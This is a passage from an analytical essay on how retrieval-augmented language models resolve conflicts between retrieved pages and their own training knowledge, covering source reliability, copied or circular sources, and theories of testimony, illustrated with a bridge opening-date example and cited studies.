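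When a source with a stated track record reported the coin's probability of heads, these models gave the report only as much weight as 0.7 to 2.1 tosses. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because an ideal observer would also drop a report that the tosses contradict. But when the prompt told the models to assume a probability, none of them revised it, whatever the tosses showed.

The experiment did not involve retrieval. If the result carries over to retrieval, the way a system presents a page could matter as much as the page's content. A model would abandon a figure presented as one source's report almost as soon as it saw contrary evidence, but it might never abandon the same figure if it were instructed to answer only from the documents.

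For a fixed fact like an opening year, a model needs only $p$ and $r$ to handle one page. Weight matters more for quantities that people estimate from many observations, such as how often high winds close the bridge. Even for fixed facts, $p$ does not fully predict how a model will behave. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measured how well a belief survives alongside other claims that the model does not reject. A model might be equally sure that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also find it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, which makes the belief about Oslo more fragile. In 83% of the combinations of model and subject, fragile beliefs moved more than stable ones of equal probability when users challenged them.

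### Four policies for a conflict

The rule gives the more probable answer, but a designer also has to decide what the assistant should do with it. The main options are to always follow the document, weigh it against what the model learned in training, report the conflict, or abstain.

The case for always following the document is strongest when the model knows little. Kawada and Kellis derive how reliable a source must be before consulting it improves accuracy:

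$$\bar r=\frac{G-P^-}{P^+-P^-}$$

Here $G$ is the model's accuracy on its own, $P^+$ is its accuracy when the source is right, and $P^-$ is its accuracy when the source is wrong. A model that always follows the source has $P^+=1$ and $P^-=0$, so the threshold is $G$. This is the rule $r>p$ applied to a whole class of questions. For a company's internal records, $G$ is close to zero and nearly any document helps. Strict following is also predictable, because whoever runs the system can trace a wrong answer to a page and correct it. But the more accurate a model is on its own, the less it gains from strict following. A document collection that is right 85% of the time helps a model that is right 60% of the time on its own, but harms one that is right 95% of the time.

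Weighing the model's confidence against the page's reliability can beat always following either one when that confidence varies from question to question. Suppose $p$ is 0.95 for half the questions and 0.6 for the rest, and the pages are right 85% of the time. Always following the page gives 85% accuracy, and always trusting memory gives 77.5%. Using whichever is more reliable for each question gives 90%. This advantage depends on calibration. If the model is right only 75% of the time when $p$ is 0.95, the same method gives 80%, which is worse than always following the page. This is a serious objection to leaving the weighing to the model, because the tested models made poor use of both their own confidence and the stated accuracy of a source. Software that compares token probabilities may do better, and Wu and colleagues improved accuracy on their questions with a simple method of this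 kind.

An assistant that reports the conflict might write that the history society's page gives 1932 but that it recalls 1934 from training. This is most useful when the odds are close, as in the example where the page's year has a probability of 0.69. The user learns that a second search is worthwhile, and may know something that settles it. But the user can't check a source for the remembered year, and if the assistant mentioned every faint disagreement, the important ones would be harder to notice.

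A model may also notice a conflict and still fail to act on it. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on conflicting stored notes about a user. The models were better at recognizing and diagnosing the conflict than at adjusting their confidence or asking the user to clarify. Results could differ when a web page conflicts with what a model learned in training, but the same gap would produce answers that mention the disagreement and then ignore it.

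Abstaining makes sense when errors would do serious harm. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $c$ points, and no answer scores zero. The assistant should then answer only if its probability of being right exceeds $c/(1+c)$. If a wrong answer is four times as bad as a right one is good, the threshold is 0.8, and the assistant should abstain because 1932 has a probability of only 0.69 and 1934 only 0.31. If a wrong answer is just as bad as a right one is good, the threshold is 0.5 and the assistant should answer 1932.

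Abstaining too often is also a failure. On 1,000 questions where the supplied memory was correct and the document false, one version of BRIDGE with GPT-3.5-turbo answered 62% correctly and refused the other 38%. Dai and colleagues present the absence of wrong answers as a sign of reliability, which it is, but the system also had the information to answer the questions it refused.

These policies can be combined. A system can weigh the evidence to estimate a probability, answer plainly when the probability is high, report the conflict when it is middling, and abstain when the stakes are too high for the evidence. For questions about the world, this seems better than any single policy, provided someone has checked the system's confidence against its accuracy on similar questions. If nobody has, following a well-maintained set of documents is the safer default.

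### Questions about a document and questions about the world

Strict deference is right when the question is about the document itself. If a tenant asks for a summary of a lease that requires 90 days' notice, the summary should say 90 days, even if the model learned in training that 30 is usual. The text of the lease determines what it requires, so $r$ is effectively 1. The same applies to translating a letter, extracting figures from a form, or describing the plot of a novel in which London is the capital of France.

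What the model learned in training may still suggest that 90 is a typing error, or that local law overrides the clause, and the tenant would want to know. The model should mention this separately rather than silently correct the figure. A small change in wording can also change the question. "What notice does the lease require?" is about the document, while "How much notice do I have to give?" is also about the law, which the lease may state incorrectly.

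When the question is about the world, strict deference to retrieved text can make a model repeat an error that it could have caught. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation. The reference answer was 30 mg, but the model answered 20 mg from memory. When they changed the document to say 300 mg, the model still answered 20 mg, whereas a strictly deferential system would have repeated the tenfold overdose. When the document said 45 mg, the model answered 45 mg. Memory offers some protection against absurd errors but much less against plausible ones. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a starker result for a newer model, GPT-5.2, whose accuracy on tasks that call for its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when plausible text contradicted that knowledge.

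A model may detect an error and still not act on it. Kawada and Kellis gave models logic problems in which checking a proposed answer is easy. Models that had correctly rejected an answer when asked only to check it still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when it was presented as outside evidence. This is a reason for a system that answers questions about drug doses to make the check a separate step. The model would assess only the page's figure, and software would withhold the answer if the figure failed the check.

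## How a model can tell a reliable source from an unreliable one

To weigh a page against its memory, a model has to estimate how likely the page is to be right, because pages don't include that probability. A historian judging the society's page on Varrow Bridge would consider how often the society's earlier dates have proved right, whether its members know anything about bridges, whether they have a reason to prefer one year to another, and whether they found the year themselves or copied it.

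A retrieved passage gives a model little help with these questions. It is often one paragraph cut from a longer page, so it may lack the footnotes and the author's name. It will contain almost nothing about the society's track record, meaning its other claims and whether they proved correct when checked. The passage may show some competence, for instance by discussing the contract for the steelwork, but a fluent writer can imitate expertise. A motive is apparent when the bridge's builder vouches for its safety, but not when the builder paid someone else to do so. Copying is detectable only if the page credits its source. A model may have learned a famous newspaper's reputation, but it probably has little more than the name of a small local society.

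### What a second page is worth

When several retrieved pages agree, a great deal depends on whether they are independent. Suppose the probability that the bridge opened in 1932 is 0.2 before any search, which is odds of 1 to 4. Two pages give 1932, and each is nine times as likely to do so if that year is right. If the pages are independent, the odds become

$$\frac{1}{4}\times 9\times 9=20.25$$

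and the probability is about 0.95. If the second page copied the first, it contributes a factor of 1 instead of 9. The odds stay at 2.25 and the probability at about 0.69. The chance of error is then 31% instead of 5%.

Usually nobody knows whether the second page is a copy. Suppose there is an even chance that it is, and that each page would give 1932 with probability 0.9 if the year is right and 0.1 if it is wrong. Once the first page has given 1932, the second page's likelihood ratio is

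$$\frac{0.5+0.5\times 0.9}{0.5+0.5\times 0.1}=\frac{0.95}{0.55}\approx 1.7$$

This raises the probability only to about 0.80. So a mere suspicion of copying removes most of what the second page would have added.

Pages can also share an origin without being copies, as when three reporters attend the same briefing and each makes their own mistakes. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much evidence such reports provide when each is right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, as 1.70 if the correlation between their errors is 0.3, as 1.27 if it is 0.6, and as one if it is 1.

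A common remedy is to instruct the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this on four models, using invented cases that stated how reliable the reports were and how strongly they depended on one another. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol followed the instruction exactly, and their answers got worse where the errors were unrelated, because they were discarding real evidence. Without the instruction, their answers had been almost exactly right. These models can evidently do the arithmetic when the prompt states how the reports depend on one another, but working out that dependence from the pages is harder.

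Whether two sources are independent depends on where their information was first gathered. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) treats sources as independent only if they rest on separate interviews, measurements or datasets, however many websites carry the information. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) makes the same point about medicine, where a second paper from the same trial can add relevant detail but does not count as a second independent study.

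### Many pages with one origin

Copying is common in the news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. The search must have missed many copies, because these articles were only about 28% of the collection. About a fifth of the matches in a labelled sample were false, mostly because of shared boilerplate such as login pages, but removing the boilerplate hardly changed the overall figure. Most of the real copies were news agency stories, articles shared between papers with the same owner, or syndicated pieces.

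The researchers then gave four models false claims about invented people, so the models could judge the claims only by the reports. The table shows how often each model accepted the claims. For the last column, the researchers added a note saying that all the reports were reprints of one agency story.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports and the note |
|---|---|---|---|
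| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

A model that interpreted the note correctly would accept the claims as often as it did with one report, but none of the four did. The two small models mostly ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim that it had usually accepted from a single report, and it rejected true claims too. It seems to have treated the note as a warning that the story was false, although the note only gave the number of sources.

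*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested circular sourcing, where pages cite one another but all trace back to a single weak source. In one scenario, every page dates the founding of an invented town, Veramoor, to 1204, and all of them depend on an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. Seven of the twelve models presented such claims as established fact in 29% to 96% of scenarios. The other five, GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models, did so in at most 5%, while accepting 79% to 100% of matching claims backed by independent records.

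Those five models could have done well just by noticing that the forum post was worded as a guess. So Jiao and colleagues wrote every page in the same neutral style and varied only which page cited which. Three of the twelve models clearly used the citation links to judge independence. GPT-5.5 called the claim established in 4 of 100 cases with a single origin and in 93 of 100 with two. The figures were 12 and 71 for o3, and 0 and 50 for Claude Opus 4.8. None of the other nine models distinguished the cases nearly as well. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the claim in 68 cases with one origin and 75 with two, and GPT-4o accepted it in all 200.

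Other models could detect the problem and still fail to act on it. When asked directly, GPT-4o recognized 97 of 100 weak-origin claims as weak or circular. But when it first wrote a briefing on the pages and then answered from the briefing alone, it called the claim established in 76 of 100 answers. Attaching its own verdict to the briefing cut this to 3. In deep research systems, one model often works from another's summaries, so those summaries should include a verdict on the sources as well as the facts.

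All of these test pages showed which page cited which, but real pages often don't. AI rewriting makes copies even harder to detect. The copy detector that Metales and colleagues used matched 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the versions reworded by three language models. Comparing the names and figures in two articles worked much better, catching 81% to 91% of the rewrites. The comparison caught only 17% of pairs in which journalists had reworked the same material, since journalists tend to add their own names and figures. A single article can therefore become several pages that look independent, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Jiao and colleagues warn that anyone who can publish web pages can already exploit this.

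### Which sources models favour

If a model cannot check a source's record or its independence, it may fall back on what kind of source it is. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured this in 13 open models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. They took invented people, buildings, events and the like, and changed one fact about each, such as a date of birth, to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting and equally plausible descriptions. They attributed the descriptions to invented government agencies, newspapers, private individuals or social media users, and the model had to pick one of the two values. Its preference for the source of value $A$ is

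$$SP=P(A\mid\text{sources named})-P(A\mid\text{no sources named})$$

If a model is choosing between two values with no sources given, it might assign $A$ a probability of 0.5. If that probability rises to 0.7 when $A$ is attributed to an agency and the other value to a social media user, the model's preference for the agency is 20 percentage points. Testing each pair in both orders prevented any tendency to choose the first option from affecting the result.

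Overall, the 13 models preferred government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of them preferred both government sources and newspapers to both individuals and social media users. Every model also preferred a description with a named source to one without, and tended to prefer newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

Repetition overturned this ranking. When the prompt contained a social media user's description twice and the agency's once, every model preferred the social media user's. The repetition moved preferences by about 30 points on average, although it added no evidence.

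Two different users agreeing would be some evidence, and when Schuster and colleagues showed models two users and two copies of the table, the shift was 34 points. When they listed both users above a single copy, the shift was only 6 points and the models still preferred the agency. The evidence was the same in both layouts, so the models were mostly responding to the repeated text rather than to the number of users it came from.

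The models' stated preferences did not always match their choices. Schuster and colleagues asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, and compared the answers with the models' behaviour across 15 contrasts between sources, or 195 cases. In 139 cases the stated preference matched the direction of the actual one but was stronger. In 38 it went the opposite way. For example, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B favoured information from younger people over older people when choosing between facts, but rated older people as more credible when asked. Asking a model which sources are credible is therefore an unreliable way to predict which ones it will follow.

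Few of the models abstained. When the prompt gave no information about sources, seven of the 13 gave the option "Can't be answered" a probability below 3%, and only Qwen2.5 32B gave it more than half. Abstaining was clearly right in that case, since nothing favoured either value. Choosing a value is easier to defend when the prompt names sources, because someone who thinks agencies are usually more accurate has a reason to choose the agency's value. Yet naming the sources made little difference to how often most models abstained.

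Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues therefore trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B to answer as the original model did when nothing was repeated. The training minimized

$$\mathcal{L}=0.2\,D\big(f_t(U)\,\|\,f_s(U)\big)+0.8\,D\big(f_t(U)\,\|\,f_s(R)\big)$$

where $f_t$ is the original model, $f_s$ is the copy in training, $U$ is a prompt without repetition, $R$ is the same prompt with one table repeated, and $D$ measures how far apart two sets of answer probabilities are. The first term preserves the model's existing preferences, and the second penalizes it for changing its answer when text is repeated.

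The copy was trained with newspapers and individuals as sources, then tested with government agencies and social media users. Before training, repeating an unattributed description that conflicted with an agency's had an effect of 45.9 points. The training and a prompt about credibility together reduced that effect by 79.2%, to 9.55 points, while the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. However, the method preserves the model's original preferences whether they are good or bad. It also includes no examples in which agreement should count, so it cannot teach a model to distinguish a repeated statement from independent confirmation.

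A one-word label can affect which documents a model cites. In *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, Abolghasemi (2026) labelled documents as written by a human or by a language model. When the relevant document had the human label and the irrelevant ones had the machine label, 57.4% of Llama 3 8B's citations were correct. When the labels were swapped and the text was unchanged, 45.7% were correct. Mistral 7B and GPT-4 also favoured documents labelled as human-written. Earlier research had found that models prefer machine-written text, but the models in those studies weren't told who wrote it.

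Source labels are easy to fake. Kawada and Kellis found that naming a source changes how much weight a model gives to a report, even when nothing in the text authenticates the name. If the name appears only as text on a page, the page's author can gain extra weight by adding a trusted one. A safer system would take the name from something the author cannot edit, such as the verified web address.

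### Showing readers that sources disagree

A system that cannot tell which of its sources is right can still report that they disagree. In *EVIDENTIALRAG*, Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026) propose a method in which a small model reads each passage and scores how strongly it supports each candidate answer. Software combines the scores and turns part of any conflict into uncertainty. The system answers directly if the uncertainty is below 0.35, describes the disagreement if it is between 0.35 and 0.65, and abstains if it is higher.

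Suppose one passage supports 1932 with a weight of 0.6 and leaves 0.4 undecided, and another supports 1934 with the same weight. The conflict between them is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, and the part both leave undecided is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. By default, 60% of the conflict counts as uncertainty, so the total uncertainty is 0.16 + 0.6 × 0.36, or about 0.38. The system tells the user that the sources disagree, which seems right.

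On a set of questions with unreliable or contradictory documents, 34.8% of the method's answers contained unsupported claims, compared with 45.3% for the best competing system. The share of conflicts the method described properly rose from 35.2% to 51.2%, and it abstained in 39% of cases instead of 25%.

Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the method treats all passages as equally reliable. It also doesn't check for copying, so a duplicate can hide a real disagreement, depending on the order of the passages. In the bridge example, if a copy of the 1932 page comes third in the list, the uncertainty falls to about 0.26, and the system answers "1932" without mentioning any disagreement. If the two copies come first, the uncertainty is 0.37 and the system still reports the conflict.

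A model is also wrong to present two sides when one of them has no good evidence. In *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam spent a week in January 2026 collecting the AI-written summaries that appeared above Google's results for searches on chemtrails and 15-minute cities. Chemtrails are an old conspiracy theory about aircraft trails, while 15-minute cities are an urban planning idea that has attracted a newer conspiracy theory. The summaries generally rejected the conspiracy theories, though often with little more than the word "misinformation". But 12.5% of those on 15-minute cities presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate.

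Adding a word like "segregation" to a search for 15-minute cities produced noticeably different summaries. A Google spokesperson told The Conversation, which published the researchers' account, that the summaries are meant to match web content to the words in the query. If so, a loaded query can fill the model's input with pages that share its assumptions, and those pages agree partly because of how the user searched. The summaries handled chemtrails better, perhaps because Google had earlier tried to demote such results or because more pages debunk the theory.

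### Assessment or stereotype

Schuster and colleagues invented the agencies in their experiment, so no model could have learned the agencies' track records. The preference for them must have come from the kind of name they had. This preference can still be rational. If government records are usually more accurate about dates of birth than social media posts are, the type of source is useful evidence when nothing better is available.

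A preference for one type of source amounts to a stereotype if it persists despite better information about the particular source. Some systems build this in. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes one that multiplies each document's relevance score by a fixed reliability score for its type of source, so an agency with a terrible record would keep its advantage unless somebody changed the reliability score.

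Swapping the track records of two sources can test whether a model assesses their reliability. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave models conflicting reports from two observers. One observer had been right in seven of eight earlier reports, the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped the records and kept everything else the same. A model that always sided with the observer with the better record would change its answer every time, an effect of 100 points.

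GPT-6 Sol scored 100 points, Kimi K2.6 scored 88 and Grok 4.3 scored 73. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33, GPT-5.4 scored 6 and Qwen3.8-27B scored zero. Yet all six identified the better record at least 98% of the time when asked. Some of these models therefore use a record they are shown, while others recognize which record is better but don't use it to decide. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) similarly found that models follow a source's answer more often as its stated past accuracy rises.

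When the sources are real, their track record is seldom in the prompt, and models do much worse. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, up to GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, then told them that one of 132 real news outlets had given a different figure. How far the models moved had almost nothing to do with the outlet's reliability. Its popularity mattered about twice as much, though both effects were small. Newer and larger models were no better. The test may be a little unfair, because an outlet's reliability on news is weak evidence of its reliability on the ratio of pupils to teachers in Angola in 1984, but that doesn't justify giving more weight to popularity. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that models' choices of news stories depended largely on the outlet and much less on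 the content.

To separate assessment from stereotype, an experiment would have to give sources records that conflict with their reputations, which neither Schuster and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues did. It would give the agency a poor record and the social media user a good one. It would then lengthen both records, because a sensible reasoner would not drop a well-founded expectation after a few mistakes. Suppose a model's general experience counts as 20 past reports for each source, with 18 right for the agency and 12 for the user. If the agency is then right in 4 of 8 new reports and the user in 7 of 8, the totals are 22 of 28 for the agency and 19 of 28 for the user, so the agency is still more reliable on the combined record. After 80 new reports each at the same rates, the agency has 58 of 100 right and the user has 82. By then, a model that assesses sources should have switched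 to the user, while one that relies on a stereotype would still follow the agency.

The same experiment could vary the topic and the source's motive. A transport ministry deserves more trust on when a bridge opened than on the side effects of a drug, and less trust than usual when it is defending its own safety record. If a model favored the ministry equally in all three cases, it would be responding only to the official name.

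A model's poor use of sources' track records is at least partly correctable. When Zhang and colleagues restated the facts about each source for Qwen3.6-27B and added a general rule for weighing evidence, the effect of swapping the records rose from about 5 points to 65. A developer can write such a rule in a few lines, but someone still has to supply the track records, which web pages rarely include.

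## Evidence of its own or a relay of testimony

A model can find the history society's page, correctly judge how reliable the society is, and still only pass on what the society wrote. The argument that retrieval makes a model a relay, which passes on testimony without adding support of its own, has three premises.

1. Retrieved documents are testimony. People wrote them to tell readers something.
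2. Passing on testimony adds no support to it.
3. A model that answers from retrieved documents only passes them on.
4. So the model's answer has no support beyond what the documents' authors supplied.

The conclusion does not follow without the third premise, because a model could receive testimony and do more than pass it on.

The premise about passing on testimony is correct if the relay's output depends only on the message it receives. Such a relay can lose some of the message's evidence but can't add any. The society's page had a likelihood ratio of 18, and an assistant that always copies the year correctly gives an answer with the same ratio. If the assistant copies 1932 correctly 95% of the time, and has a 1% chance of changing any other year to 1932, the ratio falls to about 15.

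People can be relays too. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, describe a Constable Azoulay who wonders how his wife Betty is. He asks a paperboy, who asks a woman, who shouts to a neighbour, who shouts to Betty. Betty answers "I'm fine", and the others pass her answer back to him. Only Betty vouches for the message, while the others are responsible just for passing it on accurately. If the constable objects that Betty was ill that morning, the paperboy can fairly reply that he is only repeating what he heard.

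### Documents that state a fact and documents that display it

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey holds that people testify to something when they reasonably intend to convey it, or when others reasonably take them to be conveying it (quoted in Freiman 2024, *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*). The society's sentence about 1932 is testimony in this sense, as are most factual sentences on the web. But a document can also support a claim that nobody makes in it, just as a fingerprint in an ice cream shop is evidence that someone was there, whether or not they meant to leave it.

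Suppose a search for Varrow Bridge also finds these documents:

- A toll ledger lists each day's takings, starting on 4 May 1932. The clerk testified to the takings, but nobody wrote down when the bridge opened. The first entry displays the date.
- A local statute sets a weight limit of 12 tons. It does not report the limit but creates it, so there was no earlier fact for its authors to get wrong.
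- The record of a photograph of the cracked pier contains a date that the camera wrote automatically and a caption that an archivist typed. The date is an instrument reading, and the caption is testimony.

Retrieved documents are therefore not always testimony, although most pages that assistants cite are. The owner of the website that hosts the ledger vouches only that it is the bridge's ledger. If the model works out the opening date from the first entry, it has no testimony about that date to relay.

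Calling a page testimony also doesn't rule it out as evidence. Defenders of the "assurance view" do distinguish the two, because they think a speaker who tells you something guarantees it to you, and this guarantee supports your belief in a way that evidence does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection from Lackey, in which Evelyn overhears your friend telling you that the ice cream shop is open. Your friend guaranteed nothing to Evelyn, yet her belief seems just as good as yours. A model that retrieves a page written for the society's members is in a similar position, so if Evelyn's belief is as well supported as yours, the model's claim is as well supported as a member's.

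### When a hearer may believe a speaker

Theories of testimony disagree about where a hearer's justification comes from, and so about what an intermediary could add. Reductionists hold that you need positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, that these reasons cannot ultimately rest on testimony, and that you must have no undefeated reason for doubt. On this view, testimony works through perception, memory and inference. You hear what someone said, remember that such reports have usually been right, and conclude that this one probably is too.

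Global reductionists require reasons to trust testimony in general. These are hard to get, because checking whether Alice tells the truth may require Bill's word, and checking Bill's word may require someone else's. Local reductionists require reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion, which are easier to get. But a three-year-old seems able to learn from what her parents tell her, though she has hardly any such reasons to trust them, and a traveller seems able to learn the way to his hotel from a stranger he has few reasons to trust.

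Non-reductionists hold that you may believe what people tell you unless something counts against it. Critics think this permits gullibility. In one of Lackey's examples, you see aliens drop a notebook that says, in what looks like English, that tigers have eaten some of their friends. You have no particular reason to doubt the notebook and no reason to believe it.

If reductionists are right, a user who knows nothing about the history society has little justification for believing its page. An assistant that checked the society's earlier dates could give the user reasons to trust the page, and would then add support even if its answer repeated the page word for word. If non-reductionists are right, the page is enough to justify the belief unless there is reason to doubt it. The assistant could still contribute by looking for such reasons, such as the newspaper report from 1934.

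Users also need a reason to trust the assistant. Thomas Reid, an early non-reductionist, based the right to believe others partly on a natural human disposition to tell the truth, which a program does not obviously share. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, concludes that a model can count as a credible expert in limited circumstances, but that its word alone does not justify belief under any of the main theories. Lackey's compromise view suits assistants better. It requires the speaker to be reliable and the hearer to have only enough reason that relying on the speaker is not irrational. A user can get modest reasons from experience with an assistant, and the assistant's reliability depends on how well the system works.

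### Whether a source can give knowledge it lacks

On the transmission view, a speaker can pass on knowledge only if she has it. Its defenders compare testimony to memory, since you cannot remember today what you never knew. Baggio, in *Counter-Closure Principles in the Age of Complex Software Systems*, discusses a precise version:

$$\text{if } R \text{ knows } p \text{ solely from } S\text{'s testimony that } p\text{, then } S \text{ knows } p$$

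Here $R$ is the receiver, $S$ is the sender and $p$ is the claim. This is a counter-closure principle, which goes from what someone has learned back to what its source must have known. Closure principles go from known premises to the conclusions that someone can draw from them. If models have no beliefs, and knowledge requires belief, then the counter-closure principle implies that nobody could know when the bridge opened just from a model's answer.

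Lackey's best-known counterexample is Stella, a creationist who teaches biology to nine- and ten-year-olds. She has read the textbooks and tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She does not believe this, so she does not know it, but her pupils seem to learn it from her anyway. Baggio argues that an AI system with no beliefs is in the same position, because competent use of reliable methods and sources is what matters.

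Critics reply that somebody earlier in the chain, such as the textbook's author, did know. This suggests a weaker principle, that only the first person in the chain needs to know. A retrieval system can satisfy it easily. If the society's archivist knows the year, the user can come to know it through a model that does not know it. But this is close to what defenders of the relay view already say.

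Lackey has two answers to the charge that Stella is a mere conduit. A disbeliever could also have written the textbook, and if Stella had believed the lesson, everyone would have credited her with teaching it. These answers support the claim that a source need not believe what it conveys, but they don't show that Stella added any evidence. Her pupils depend on the research behind the textbook, and she would strengthen their position only by doing something more, such as choosing the more accurate of two textbooks.

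Another of Lackey's cases suggests that an intermediary can improve a hearer's position by leaving something out. An eye doctor wrongly tells Persia that her eye drops will make her vision unreliable for three hours. She ignores him, sees a badger in the car park and tells Fred. Persia should have doubted her eyes, but Fred never heard the warning and has good reason to trust her, so he seems to know about the badger although she does not. An assistant that omits a mistaken correction notice from a page could help its user in the same way. Routinely omitting such notices would be a terrible policy, however, because most warnings and corrections are justified.

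Checking can also make a hearer's belief safer than the testimony it came from, where a belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. Luzzi (2019) defends a case of this kind from Sanford Goldberg, in which a hearer forms a safe belief from unsafe testimony. A retrieval system could work this way if an unreliable model drafts the answers and a good checker blocks the false ones. The user's belief would then have support that the draft lacked.

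### From quotation to inference

Whether a model is a relay depends on what it does with its sources. Suppose the society's page reads "The bridge opened to traffic in May 1932", a tourist website gives the year as 1930, and a newspaper describes an opening ceremony in June 1934. The search also finds the toll ledger and the accounts of the old ferry.

| Step | What the answer says | Errors the step can add |
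|---|---|---|
| Quote | "The bridge opened to traffic in May 1932" | Changed words, the wrong source, or a cut that alters the meaning |
| Paraphrase | The bridge opened in 1932 | A lost qualification or a shifted meaning |
| Select | The society gives 1932 (the tourist website goes unmentioned) | Omission of the better source or of contrary evidence |
| Reconcile | Traffic began in 1932, and the official ceremony followed in 1934 | A false explanation of a real disagreement |
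| Infer | Within a year, the bridge took more money than the ferry ever had | A faulty calculation or an unstated false assumption |

Quoting and paraphrasing both relay what a source says. Paraphrasing takes more skill, like translation, but at best it preserves the support that the source supplied, and it can easily weaken it. If the society had written that the bridge "probably" opened in 1932, and the assistant left out "probably", it would have turned a guess into a plain statement.

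Selection can add support. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, gives a simple formula for a user who filters a chatbot's statements, and it works equally well for a model that filters pages. Let $a$ be the share of pages that are right, and let $b$ be the probability that the model judges a page correctly, accepting it if it is right and rejecting it if it is wrong. Then

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{ab}{ab+(1-a)(1-b)}$$

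If 60% of pages are right and the model judges 90% of them correctly, about 93% of the pages it accepts are right. The model's acceptance multiplies the odds that a page is right, initially 1.5 to 1, by 9. This likelihood ratio of 9 makes the acceptance evidence in its own right. If the model's judgments are no better than chance, $b$ is 0.5 and still only 60% of the accepted pages are right.

A model therefore does more than relay testimony when it selects pages, if its choices distinguish true claims from false ones. Choosing pages only by relevance does not do this. A filter that seldom rejects anything also adds little. If 60% of the pages are correct, and the model accepts 90% of those but also 60% of the wrong ones, 69% of the accepted pages are correct.

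Models differ widely in how well they filter claims. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, some models used a source's track record when the prompt stated it, and others ignored it. Real pages seldom state a track record. A model can also use its memory to reject implausible claims.

To reconcile sources, a model has to work out why they disagree, and sometimes whether sources that appear to agree really do. In an example from the Stanford encyclopedia, two detectives each tell you that exactly one person robbed a restaurant. One has excellent evidence that it was Steph, and the other has equally clear evidence that it was Seth, so their evidence conflicts even though their statements agree. Similarly, two pages might both say that a single firm built Varrow Bridge, although their footnotes name different firms. A model that only relayed the pages would report that they agree, while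 one that compared the footnotes would have a reason for doubt that neither page contains. But it could also invent a merger between the two firms to explain the difference.

A model can infer a claim that no source states. Baggio calls a system that does this an originator, as opposed to an intermediary. In one of his examples, a medical system examines a patient's symptoms, scans and history, suggests a rare disorder that the doctors had missed, and recommends an antibody test that would confirm it. The test result would provide much of the evidence for the diagnosis, but the doctors would not have known to look for it without the system. Baggio's stronger example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which produced structures that biologists had been unable to work out. AlphaFold shows that software can originate knowledge, but because it does not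 summarize documents, it does not show how often a search assistant does so.

An error in a source does not always ruin an inference. In Ted Warfield's example, a man sees 2:58 on his watch and concludes he is not late for a meeting at seven. The time is actually 2:57, but he still knows he is not late. Baggio explains that the man could correct the time and reach the same conclusion from a nearby truth. Likewise, if the bridge actually opened two days after the ledger's first date, a model could still correctly infer that it opened before the ceremony in 1934.

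A model might instead read the mistyped date of 1932 for a bridge that opened in 1934, and infer that some bridge in the county opened in 1932. Another bridge did open that year, so the conclusion is true, but only by luck. If the date were corrected, the model would have no reason to believe the conclusion.

### Instrument, testifier or something else

Philosophers have proposed several ways to classify beliefs that people form from machine output. The oldest treats the machine as an instrument. Goldberg once argued that a belief based on a thermometer reading is only as justified as your grounds for trusting the thermometer, such as its track record. When you rely on a speaker, your justification also depends on how well she formed her own belief. But theories of instruments mostly concern readings such as a temperature, while a search assistant produces sentences about almost any subject.

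Freiman and Miller call a machine's output quasi-testimony if its designers built it to produce something that seems like testimony to the audience, and if the output conforms to a norm like those that govern human testimony. They note that an airport announcement does the same job whether an employee or a computer makes it. An answer with citations fits the category well, because it looks like a researcher's report and people expect each source to support the sentence that cites it. An answer with an invented citation breaks that norm, so a strict reading of the definition would exclude it. That seems wrong, since a witness who lies is still giving testimony.

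Freiman later suggested a separate category, technology-based belief, for beliefs that come from natural-language statements by a non-human source. His 2024 paper adds AI-testimony, which has three conditions: the output states something, no other human is directly involved in generating or delivering it, and it seems to the audience like human speech. Retrieval makes the second condition hard to apply, because when an assistant quotes the society's page, a person wrote the sentence but a machine chose and delivered it.

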